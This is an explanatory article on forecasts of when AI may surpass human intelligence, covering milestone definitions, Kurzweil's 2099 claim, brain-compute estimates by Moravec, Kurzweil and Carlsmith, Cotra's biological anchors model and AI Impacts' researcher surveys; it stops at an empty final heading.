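# When AI might surpass human intelligence, and whether humans will be a small minority of intelligent life after 2099

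## What is being forecast, and what does the claim about 2099 say?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that people have to think to do. Researchers have tried for most of the field's history to predict when such systems will equal or surpass the human mind, and recent predictions range from 2027 to the twenty-second century. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a much more far-reaching forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes a world in 2099 where minds that run on computers far outnumber people who still think with ordinary brain cells.

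Researchers have estimated when AI might surpass human intelligence by surveying experts, running panels of practised forecasters, building mathematical models and measuring what successive AI systems can do. The claim that humans will be a small minority of intelligent life after 2099, by contrast, is one author's speculation, which others have often repeated. It depends on questions that no survey can settle, such as whether a computer copy of a brain would be a person. For the claim to come true, AI would very likely have to surpass human intelligence first, since computers that couldn't do human work would hardly count as intelligent life. It is much less clear that humans would become a small minority if AI did surpass them.

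### What counts as surpassing human intelligence

Machines have long surpassed people at single tasks without being called more intelligent. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and in 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. So a forecaster has to specify how much of human ability the machine must cover, which humans it must beat, and sometimes at what price. The table lists the usual milestones, roughly from easiest to hardest to reach.

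| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | All the programming at a leading AI company, which would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All of AI research: a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Most cognitive work, as well as people or better |
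| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the top human experts, and so all white-collar work |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task, without human help, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour (FAOL) | Every occupation, in full |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, much better than the best humans |

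An automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher would matter first within the AI industry. Forecasters watch for them because AI that does AI research could bring every later milestone forward. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses both terms. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The group splits AI research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder can replace a company's whole coding staff using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A superhuman AI researcher must do that and also match the research taste of the company's best researcher using 1% of that computing power. The definitions limit computing power because an AI that needed all of the company's chips to write the code could not replace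 the staff in practice.

Even this one group has changed the milestone it forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, used a "superhuman coder" as its main milestone, meaning an AI as productive as a company with thirty copies of every programmer, each as competent as the company's best and working thirty times as fast. An automated coder is much less capable than that, so a forecast date for one does not apply to the other.

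The group's test for TED-AI imagines a system placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system would have to be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It would not need to automate them all at once, but it would have to be able to automate any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. For superintelligence, a system's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional, measured in standard deviations (a statistical unit of spread). If the best human in some profession is 4 standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would be 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 above it, a level no one would reach in a human population of any realistic size.

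HLMI and FAOL come from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Both include physical work such as roofing, as well as mental work such as tax law, so their place in the table is open to dispute. A superintelligence might be far better than any person at every kind of thinking but still lack the robots to repair a roof, in which case it would arrive before full automation. Or it might design those robots within a year or two, and then the order would hardly matter.

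AGI is the loosest of these terms. The AI Futures Project describes it as AI that can do almost everything and prefers narrower terms when precision matters, but it uses AGI to mean TED-AI in the charts of its August 2026 update. The group also counts a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, with a median of 2050, as an AGI forecast. But Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

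### How to read a date

Careful forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and report the median, the year by which they give the event a 50% chance. The median alone doesn't show how wide or uneven that spread is. In December 2025, Lifland gave the automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, and 90% only by 2085. His median was five years after the 10% date but more than fifty years before the 90% date. About three months later, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median to mid-2030. A group's median is usually the middle member's forecast, with half the group earlier and half later.

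Many forecasts are also conditional. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Her conditional median is 2050, but her unconditional probability of AGI by then is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Her unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, which could easily be 2070. Reporting her forecast as "AGI by 2050" omits the condition and makes her median seem perhaps twenty years earlier than it is.

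Conditions can also concern what people do. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", without, for example, governments intervening to slow it. The group had previously been unclear about this, as its supplementary notes implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some members assumed there would be none. A reader who expects governments to intervene should therefore expect later dates, even if they accept the group's technical assumptions.

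Definitions can shift a date even further. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, as the AI Futures Project summarises it, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines can do every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so machines that reached the first milestone could presumably reach the second. Some of the gap is probably due to hasty answers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues suspect that most of the experts had not thought much about forecasting AGI, and the answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the question fixed a year and asked for a probability or fixed a probability and asked for a year.

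But people who have thought hard about the question can give dates that are just as far apart because they define AGI differently. Two engineers could agree about every measurement and expect exactly the same progress. One might use "AGI" to mean a system that does most desk work, and forecast 2032. The other might require that machines can also run a hospital ward or rewire an old house, and forecast 2070.

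A narrower milestone helps, though not completely. One way to date the automated coder is to extrapolate the length of programming task that AI can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo, who uses this method, is unsure whether the threshold should be a month's work at an 80% success rate or a hundred years' work. The two thresholds are about ten doublings apart. At the doubling time of roughly four months that he cites for recent systems, the choice between them moves the date by more than three years, even if everyone agrees on the trend.

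### The claim in Kurzweil's book

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* has separate chapters of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In the last, Kurzweil describes life in 2099 but gives no probability. In these chapters he also talks with an invented young woman, Molly, who seems to live in whichever year is under discussion while he stays in the present. The chapters are closer in form to a scenario than to the forecasts above.

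The claim rests on a few statements in the 2099 chapter. Humans who exist as software vastly outnumber those whose minds still run on neurons. Most conscious entities have no permanent body. People without computer implants in their brains cannot converse meaningfully with those who have them.

The popular claim that humans will become "a small minority" of intelligent life seems to come from later summaries of the book, not from Kurzweil's own text. It is a fair paraphrase of "vastly outnumber", but it compares humans with all other intelligent life, whereas Kurzweil compared two kinds of human. Readers who see only the paraphrase will naturally picture people surrounded by alien machines.

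The date also differs from Kurzweil's. He described 2099 itself, so on his account the change is complete by then. "After 2099" may have arisen because 2099 is the last dated heading in his sequence of predictions, which makes it look like a starting point. If biological humans still make up most of the minds on Earth in 2099, the book's claim is false, but the "after 2099" version could still come true at any later date.

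Kurzweil counts the software minds as human because he thinks a person is a pattern, not a particular collection of atoms, and that the same pattern can exist in different media at different times. He reaches this view through thought experiments about brain scans and implants. It fits the "connectionist" thinking of his early career, which The New Republic's *The Prophet* summarizes as treating intelligence as the product of a complex but replicable web of relations between neurons. Kurzweil thinks the person is replicable too. If a brain is scanned in enough detail and the result is run on a computer, "we will be software, not hardware", and how long a person lives will depend on how often they make backups. His claim is therefore about biological humans. He did not forecast that something else would replace humanity, and by his count there would be far more humans in 2099 than now, most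 of them without bodies.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also expected superhuman machines but did not share that picture. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He then asked whether anyone could guide events so that humans survive. That question is much less pressing for Kurzweil, because he regards humanity's successors as human.

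Unlike Vinge's version, Kurzweil's requires that minds can be copied and that the copies are conscious. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, brain scientists find such scenarios naive, "often laughably so". Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate who directed the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, objected that every brain is unique and constantly changes with experience, and that the enthusiasts vastly underestimate its complexity. On whether the copies would be conscious, the philosopher John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil's book, argued that a computer only manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it, so Deep Blue had not been playing chess at all. Kurzweil replied that no single neuron understands anything either, yet neurons together produce a conscious mind.

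Neither objection applies to the milestones in the table, which concern only performance. An automated coder need not be conscious, and building one doesn't require scanning a brain. AI could therefore outperform people at every task even if the software humans counted in Kurzweil's version of the 2099 claim never exist.

### A minority of what?

Kurzweil's claim compares the number of humans with the number of other intelligent beings. If ten billion people are alive in 2099, and a small minority means less than a tenth, the claim would be true only if Earth had more than ninety billion nonhuman minds. Counting them would also require a rule for what counts as one mind, since software can run in many copies or stop for a year and resume.

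Biological humans could be doing only a minority of the world's thinking long before they are outnumbered. In an e-mail for LiveScience's *Intelligent robots will overtake humans by 2100, experts say* (2013), Kurzweil wrote that by 2045 "computers will be billions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence". He could have meant the intelligence of all humans together or of one human. If he meant all humans, brains would do less than a billionth of the world's thinking half a century before 2099, regardless of how many minds, if any, the computers housed. If he meant one human, computers a few billion times more powerful would only match humanity as a whole. Both readings equate computing power with thought, which is a large assumption.

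Another measure is power, meaning who decides what happens, and neither numbers nor intelligence alone determines it. LiveScience describes another group of thinkers, who expect humans to give up most of their abilities and gradually be absorbed into AI-based organisms, much like the mitochondria that produce energy in our cells. A human cell can hold hundreds of mitochondria, but they don't run the body. Conversely, a few biological humans who own the computers and can switch them off might be outnumbered and outthought but still be in charge. Vinge's line about the end of the human era is closest to a claim about power, and it doesn't require a large population of machines. Ten billion people would outnumber a single superintelligence ten billion to one, but they might do very little of the thinking, and their numbers wouldn't guarantee them power.

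## Can the date be calculated from the computing power of the brain?

The oldest method of predicting when AI will reach human level treats the brain as a computer of unknown speed. A forecaster estimates that speed, works out how much computing power a fixed sum of money buys each year, and extends the trend until the same sum buys as much as a brain has. This gives a date for affordable hardware, but human-level AI would arrive then only if hardware is all that machines lack. Most of the dispute about the method is over whether that is true.

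### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, whose work engineers could already partly imitate. The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement and sends the results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that it processes about ten images a second and makes a million detections in each. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so a computer would need 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ (a billion) instructions per second to do the retina's job. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain.

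Deep Blue offered a check on the brain estimate. It played chess about as well as Kasparov, and its specialised chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

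The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the target, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec saw no reason to spend that on one artificial worker when millions of human workers were available. He looked instead for the year when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every eighteen months in the 1980s and about every twelve months by the late 1990s. By extending this trend, he arrived at a date in the 2020s.

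Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold in two decades. As he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he got 10¹² in the 1970s by counting the brain's switching operations. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because the brain's neurons tend to be larger than the retina's, and got 10¹⁴. The method's great attraction, though, is that it tolerates bad estimates. A hundredfold error is less than seven doublings, so if computing power doubles every year, the error moves the date by less than seven years.

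Moravec seems to have thought that the intelligence would come some time after the hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers of this speed to start rivalling people by 2050.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that the falling price of computing was one case of a general law. An evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to create the next, and so speeds up. As it becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, which increases its rate of growth. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculating machines and found that integrated circuits were the fifth technology to continue the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between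 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil gives the mathematical version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is computing speed per unit of cost, and W is the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, dW/dt = c₂V. Then dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially. He next assumes that the resources spent on computing, N, also grow exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that the growth of knowledge depends on both speed and resources, dW/dt = c₂NV. W is then proportional to exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]. Because the exponent itself grows exponentially, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

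The algebra is correct, but the result depends mostly on the first assumption. Suppose instead that each improvement needs more knowledge than the last, so that V grows only as W raised to some power less than one. Then the same exponentially growing resources produce an ordinary exponential, with a constant doubling time in the long run. Past data are needed to decide between the two cases.

In an interview in Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil puts the brain's computing power at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, or 200 for each of its hundred trillion connections. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicts that $1,000 will buy about one human brain's worth of computing in 2019 (though its chapter on that year gives $4,000) and about a thousand brains' worth in 2029. A thousandfold rise in ten years means doubling every year.

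The 2005 appendix uses a slightly lower figure, 10¹⁶, for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. Simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. Even with the lower figure, the forecast date for $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain slips to about 2023. One cent would buy the same amount in about 2037, and $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race, in about 2049.

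### Checking the brain and the price

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher with a background in philosophy, re-examined the brain estimate for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. His report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and speed in FLOP per second. He put most weight on a calculation based on the brain's mechanisms, and he explains that calculation in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

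The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He also allows between a hundred and a million FLOP per second to compute whether each neuron fires, which gives the same range for 10¹¹ neurons. He thinks learning probably needs no more than this, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling are mostly too slow or too rare to add much.

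Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Saying that an amount is enough is a weaker claim than saying it is equivalent to the brain's computing power, because a more efficient design might need less, just as a better design for an old bridge might use half as many bricks.

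Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ is well within Carlsmith's range, but the retina is poor evidence for it. Besides detecting edges and motion, retinas anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's estimate for the retina. Scaling up to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the multiplier can be anything from a thousand to a million depending on whether one scales by neurons, synapses, volume or energy. Carlsmith uses these networks to estimate 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the whole brain, but he is very unsure of the figures and gives them little weight.

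Prices are easier to check. By Carlsmith's figures, Nvidia's V100 chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 10¹³ for each $1,000. Kurzweil had projected 2 × 10¹⁶ for 2019, so $1,000 bought about a two-thousandth of what he expected. At the same rate, $4,000 bought about a five-hundredth of what he expected for that price. Moravec's target was only ten times what $1,000 bought in 2020, and his forecast still had the rest of the decade to run. These comparisons favour both forecasts because they use the price and peak speed of a bare chip, and a working machine costs more and runs slower.

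Kurzweil's later data show where his series went wrong. The curve in his 2005 appendix for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

S = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11]

which implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The actual gain was about 11,200 times after inflation, according to Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, which is slower than the one year he reported in 2001. Computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, but the rate of growth stopped rising, as one would expect if each improvement is harder than the last. So the evidence supports a law of steady returns better than a law of accelerating ones.

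The table shows what follows if computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months from the V100's price in 2020.

| Target | FLOP per second | Original forecast for $1,000 | Date at sixteen-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain, Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | About 2024 |
| One brain, Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | None | About 2029 |
| One brain, Kurzweil (2005) | 10¹⁶ | About 2023 | About 2033 |
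| One brain, top of Carlsmith's main range | 10¹⁷ | None | About 2038 |
| Ten billion brains, Kurzweil (2005) | 10²⁶ | About 2049 | About 2078 |

At this rate, $1,000 in 2026 buys about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is the computing power of two brains by Moravec's estimate and about a fortieth of one by Kurzweil's. Estimates for a single brain differ by a factor of a thousand, but that changes the date by only about fourteen years. The last row is much less certain because it depends on prices falling at the same rate for another half-century.

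### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's two best-known dates cannot be calculated from the price of one brain's worth of computing power alone. He expects a computer to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, which means that judges conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person. He made this forecast in 1999 and repeated it in 2005 and 2024. He argues that such a machine would be well ahead of the best humans in most fields and would have to hide this to pass, because instantly giving the correct answer to every mathematics problem would show that it was a computer.

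Kurzweil's 2029 date also required the software to be ready by then. He expected researchers to find it by studying the brain. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases both double about every year, and working models of brain regions follow soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never says how many years "fast" progress in software would take, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready by 2029.

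Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the "singularity", when change becomes too fast for unaided people to follow, comes from a different calculation. He assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. In the early 2030s, he says, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, so a year's spending will buy 10²⁶, the same as ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ and a year's spending to buy 10³⁵, a billion times the power of all human brains together.

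Nothing in the calculation justifies a threshold of a billion. AI Impacts points out that if machines adding a billion humanities' worth of computing power each year would transform the world in the 2040s, it is unclear why machines adding one humanity's worth each year would not do so in the early 2030s. The billion also depends on prices falling as he expected, and they have not. If computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months from the V100 onward, and his other assumptions held, the machines made in 2045 would have about forty times the computing power of all human brains. That would still be a great deal if computing power were the same thing as intelligence.

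In the 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps 2045 as the date of the singularity, which he describes as a merger of people and computers. He predicts that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that by 2045 this will have multiplied the power of their minds many millions of times.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 2020. That was above Carlsmith's main range for the brain, but nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. If his range is right, the remaining obstacle by then was software.

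Modern AI developers create most of that software by training a neural network rather than writing code by hand. They run the network on a huge number of examples and adjust its connections, which takes far more computing than using the trained network. For instance, Carlsmith notes that an image classifier called ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. It is therefore better to ask when someone will be able to afford the training.

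Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built a model to answer it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, forecast "transformative AI" (the TAI of the title). As the research group Epoch AI explains in its summary, the model treats computing as a key bottleneck to progress. It starts with the total FLOP that training would need using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew that number, so Cotra spread her probability over several guesses drawn from biology, which she called anchors:

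- The computing that one brain performs while a person grows up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for thirty years, about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The training of a network about as powerful as a brain, with separate versions for tasks that take seconds, weeks or years. A longer task costs more because the network has to run through more of it before finding out how well it did.
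- The computing that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. Cotra counted only nematode worms, because they make every other animal a rounding error.

She gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and gave the other 10% to the possibility that all of them are too low. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Three trends make the required training more affordable over time. Developers spend more on their largest training runs, hardware gives more FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for the same result. The "effective" computing a developer can afford in a given year is that year's spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by the accumulated gain from algorithms. The model's probability that training is affordable by that year is the share of Cotra's distribution at or below that amount. For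 example, if a developer could afford an effective 10³⁰ FLOP in some year, and Cotra put a 20% chance on 10³⁰ or less being enough, the probability would be 20%.

Her median estimate was about 2052, and different assumptions moved it anywhere from 2036 to 2100. In 2022 she brought her own forecast forward to about 2040. Some of the model's defenders never wanted a precise date from it. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* grants most of the specific criticisms but still defends the method as useful for limiting the range. Others doubted that affordable training would be enough to bring about transformative AI. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that forecasters in a tournament gave their own values for some of the inputs, but expected transformative AI later than the model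 predicted using those values.

### Which inputs were wrong

In 2025, with five years of data to compare with the model, John Crox published a report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of it. Davidson had added AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of Crox's criticisms also apply to the original.

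Cotra and Davidson got spending and hardware prices nearly right, which is impressive given how large the spending became. They left out the lengthening of training runs, which was a smaller error. Their large error was in algorithms. They expected the computing needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and it actually fell by a factor of about 3. Overall they expected effective computing to grow 3.6 times a year, against an actual 10.7. Growing by a factor of 10¹², which is roughly the distance the model had to cover, takes about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. (Cotra's date is later than 22 years from 2020 partly because spending cannot outgrow the economy for ever.)

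Cotra based the figure for algorithms on limited evidence, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her chief source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computing successive image classifiers needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every sixteen months. For transformative AI, Cotra assumed slower progress of a factor of 1.3 a year, or a halving about every two and a half years, partly because researchers could not optimise directly for a system that did not yet exist.

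But her caution explains only part of the error. Halving every sixteen months is a factor of 1.7 a year, still far below 3. The choice of AlexNet was a bigger problem. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, on which people have already made the simple improvements, and a hard one. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, unlike work at the frontier of AI.

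Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten remarks that this matches the current mood among forecasters. That is true, but it doesn't validate the model, since the forecasters could also be wrong. A sounder lesson is that Cotra's model had too narrow a spread of dates, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had warned of this kind of overconfidence, because the model used fixed values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in hardware prices when it should have used ranges.

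### Is the hardware what matters?

The main objection to this approach predates these models. In the 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If he was right, the date can't be calculated from the price of computing. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, disputed Kurzweil's version on similar grounds, doubting that understanding of the brain was growing fast enough to supply the software.

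Moravec replied with the history of robotics, his own field. Robots of the 1970s and 1980s had computers running at about a million instructions per second and could track a white line. At a hundred million, they could follow roads. Programs for reading print and recognising speech also improved as their hardware got faster, and came to rely more on learning.

Kurzweil makes a similar case with neural networks. In 1964, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told him that networks with many layers would overcome the limits of his single-layer machine, the Perceptron. For decades, such networks needed more computing power and data than were available. Between 1969 and 2016, the computing power a dollar could buy grew about 2.8 billion times, and many-layered networks are now behind the most striking advances in AI. This is good evidence that inadequate hardware can hold back a sound idea for half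 a century. The example also weakens Kurzweil's argument for 2029, because he had expected to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, but the method that worked was training networks on data.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, distrusted Cotra's anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Engineers went from being unable to build an aeroplane in 1900 to being able to build one in 1920, and a gradual rise in efficiency does not describe that change well. This argument supports earlier dates, because if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers had decades to find better ones.

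Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra was mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress. The main break it sees since 2020 came around 2024, when developers began giving models more computing power to use while answering, but it considers this too small to be the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky was still closer on the date, because existing methods succeeded sooner than Cotra's model predicted.

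The growth figures suggest that both camps were partly right. Effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, with a factor of 3.6 from more hardware and a factor of 3 from better algorithms. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms account for nearly half the growth. A forecast based on hardware alone would have missed that share. McCarthy was therefore right that methods mattered about as much as machines, though the methods improved steadily and did not depend on the arrival of five geniuses. These figures include only improvements that can be measured as savings in computing. If AGI needs an ability that no amount of training with present methods produces, extending both trends will give a date that is too early.

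The anchors remain untested. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective argues that they have held up well, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-like network trained on tasks of hours to days, would barely change the model's result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that estimating the computing needed for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Neither side can show how much computing AGI needs until somebody trains one. Kokotajlo has praised the model, but according to the same reply he kept only its framework and replaced the biology with his own estimates of the computing needed.

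## When do AI researchers expect machines to outperform people?

Nobody yet knows how much computing power AGI needs, so a second approach is to ask AI researchers when they expect it, leaving them to weigh hardware, algorithms and other factors. AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016 with almost identical questions. In its latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

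Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported an earlier poll, from 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050, and 90% by 2075. They used their own definition and polled different people, so the match with 2042 doesn't show that opinion hasn't changed.

### The four surveys

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences, to take its surveys. The first two surveys covered two conferences, and the later two covered six venues. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

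| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for the 2024 survey come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent the 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

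Respondents to the HLMI question are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore arrive even if shops keep human cashiers because customers like them. Respondents are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so every HLMI date in the table is conditional on that assumption.

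The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in little more than a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT appeared and AI became a subject of open letters and government hearings. Recruiting from more venues in 2023 doesn't explain the jump, because respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

Forecasts for particular tasks hardly moved over the same period. Grace and colleagues asked in both years about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay. The expected dates moved earlier by one year on average, though the dates for 11 tasks moved later. Of 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later expected dates in 2023. Since researchers expected HLMI much sooner than before without expecting these tasks much sooner, many of them were probably judging HLMI by a general impression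 of the field's pace.

The group's forecast also covers a wide range of years on either side of the 50% date. In 2023 the group gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and an 80% chance by 2110. It gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2037.

HLMI would surpass people, but not necessarily by a wide margin. Researchers in the 2023 survey therefore also estimated how long it would take after HLMI for machines to become vastly better than humans at all professions, which comes close to superintelligence. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. Both figures are conditional on HLMI, which had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. The chance of vastly better machines by 2077 is therefore about 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, plus the chance that HLMI arrives after 2047 and they still follow by 2077.

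### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% in five years, 50% in twenty and 90% in fifty. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points to get a probability for every other year. It then averages all the respondents' probabilities for each year. In the 2023 survey, that average reaches 50% in 2047, so 2047 isn't the middle respondent's date, although the word "median" suggests it is.

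Both steps involve choices, which Adamczewski (2024) tested in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts. The fitted curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. One respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve. But when Adamczewski used curves that match every point exactly, the group's result barely changed.

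The method of averaging matters much more. Suppose six out of ten researchers see a 2% chance of full automation by some year and the other four see a 95% chance. The mean is (6 × 2 + 4 × 95) / 10, or about 39%, while the median is 2%. Neither number describes the group well, since nobody in it holds a middling view. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real answers for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of researchers who think full automation by then is almost impossible and another who think it is almost certain. Opinion on HLMI was less polarised.

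Taking the median for each year instead of the mean gives a steeper curve, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly for convenience, and has very little confidence that it is an improvement. He more firmly recommends publishing the range of opinion along with the curve.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

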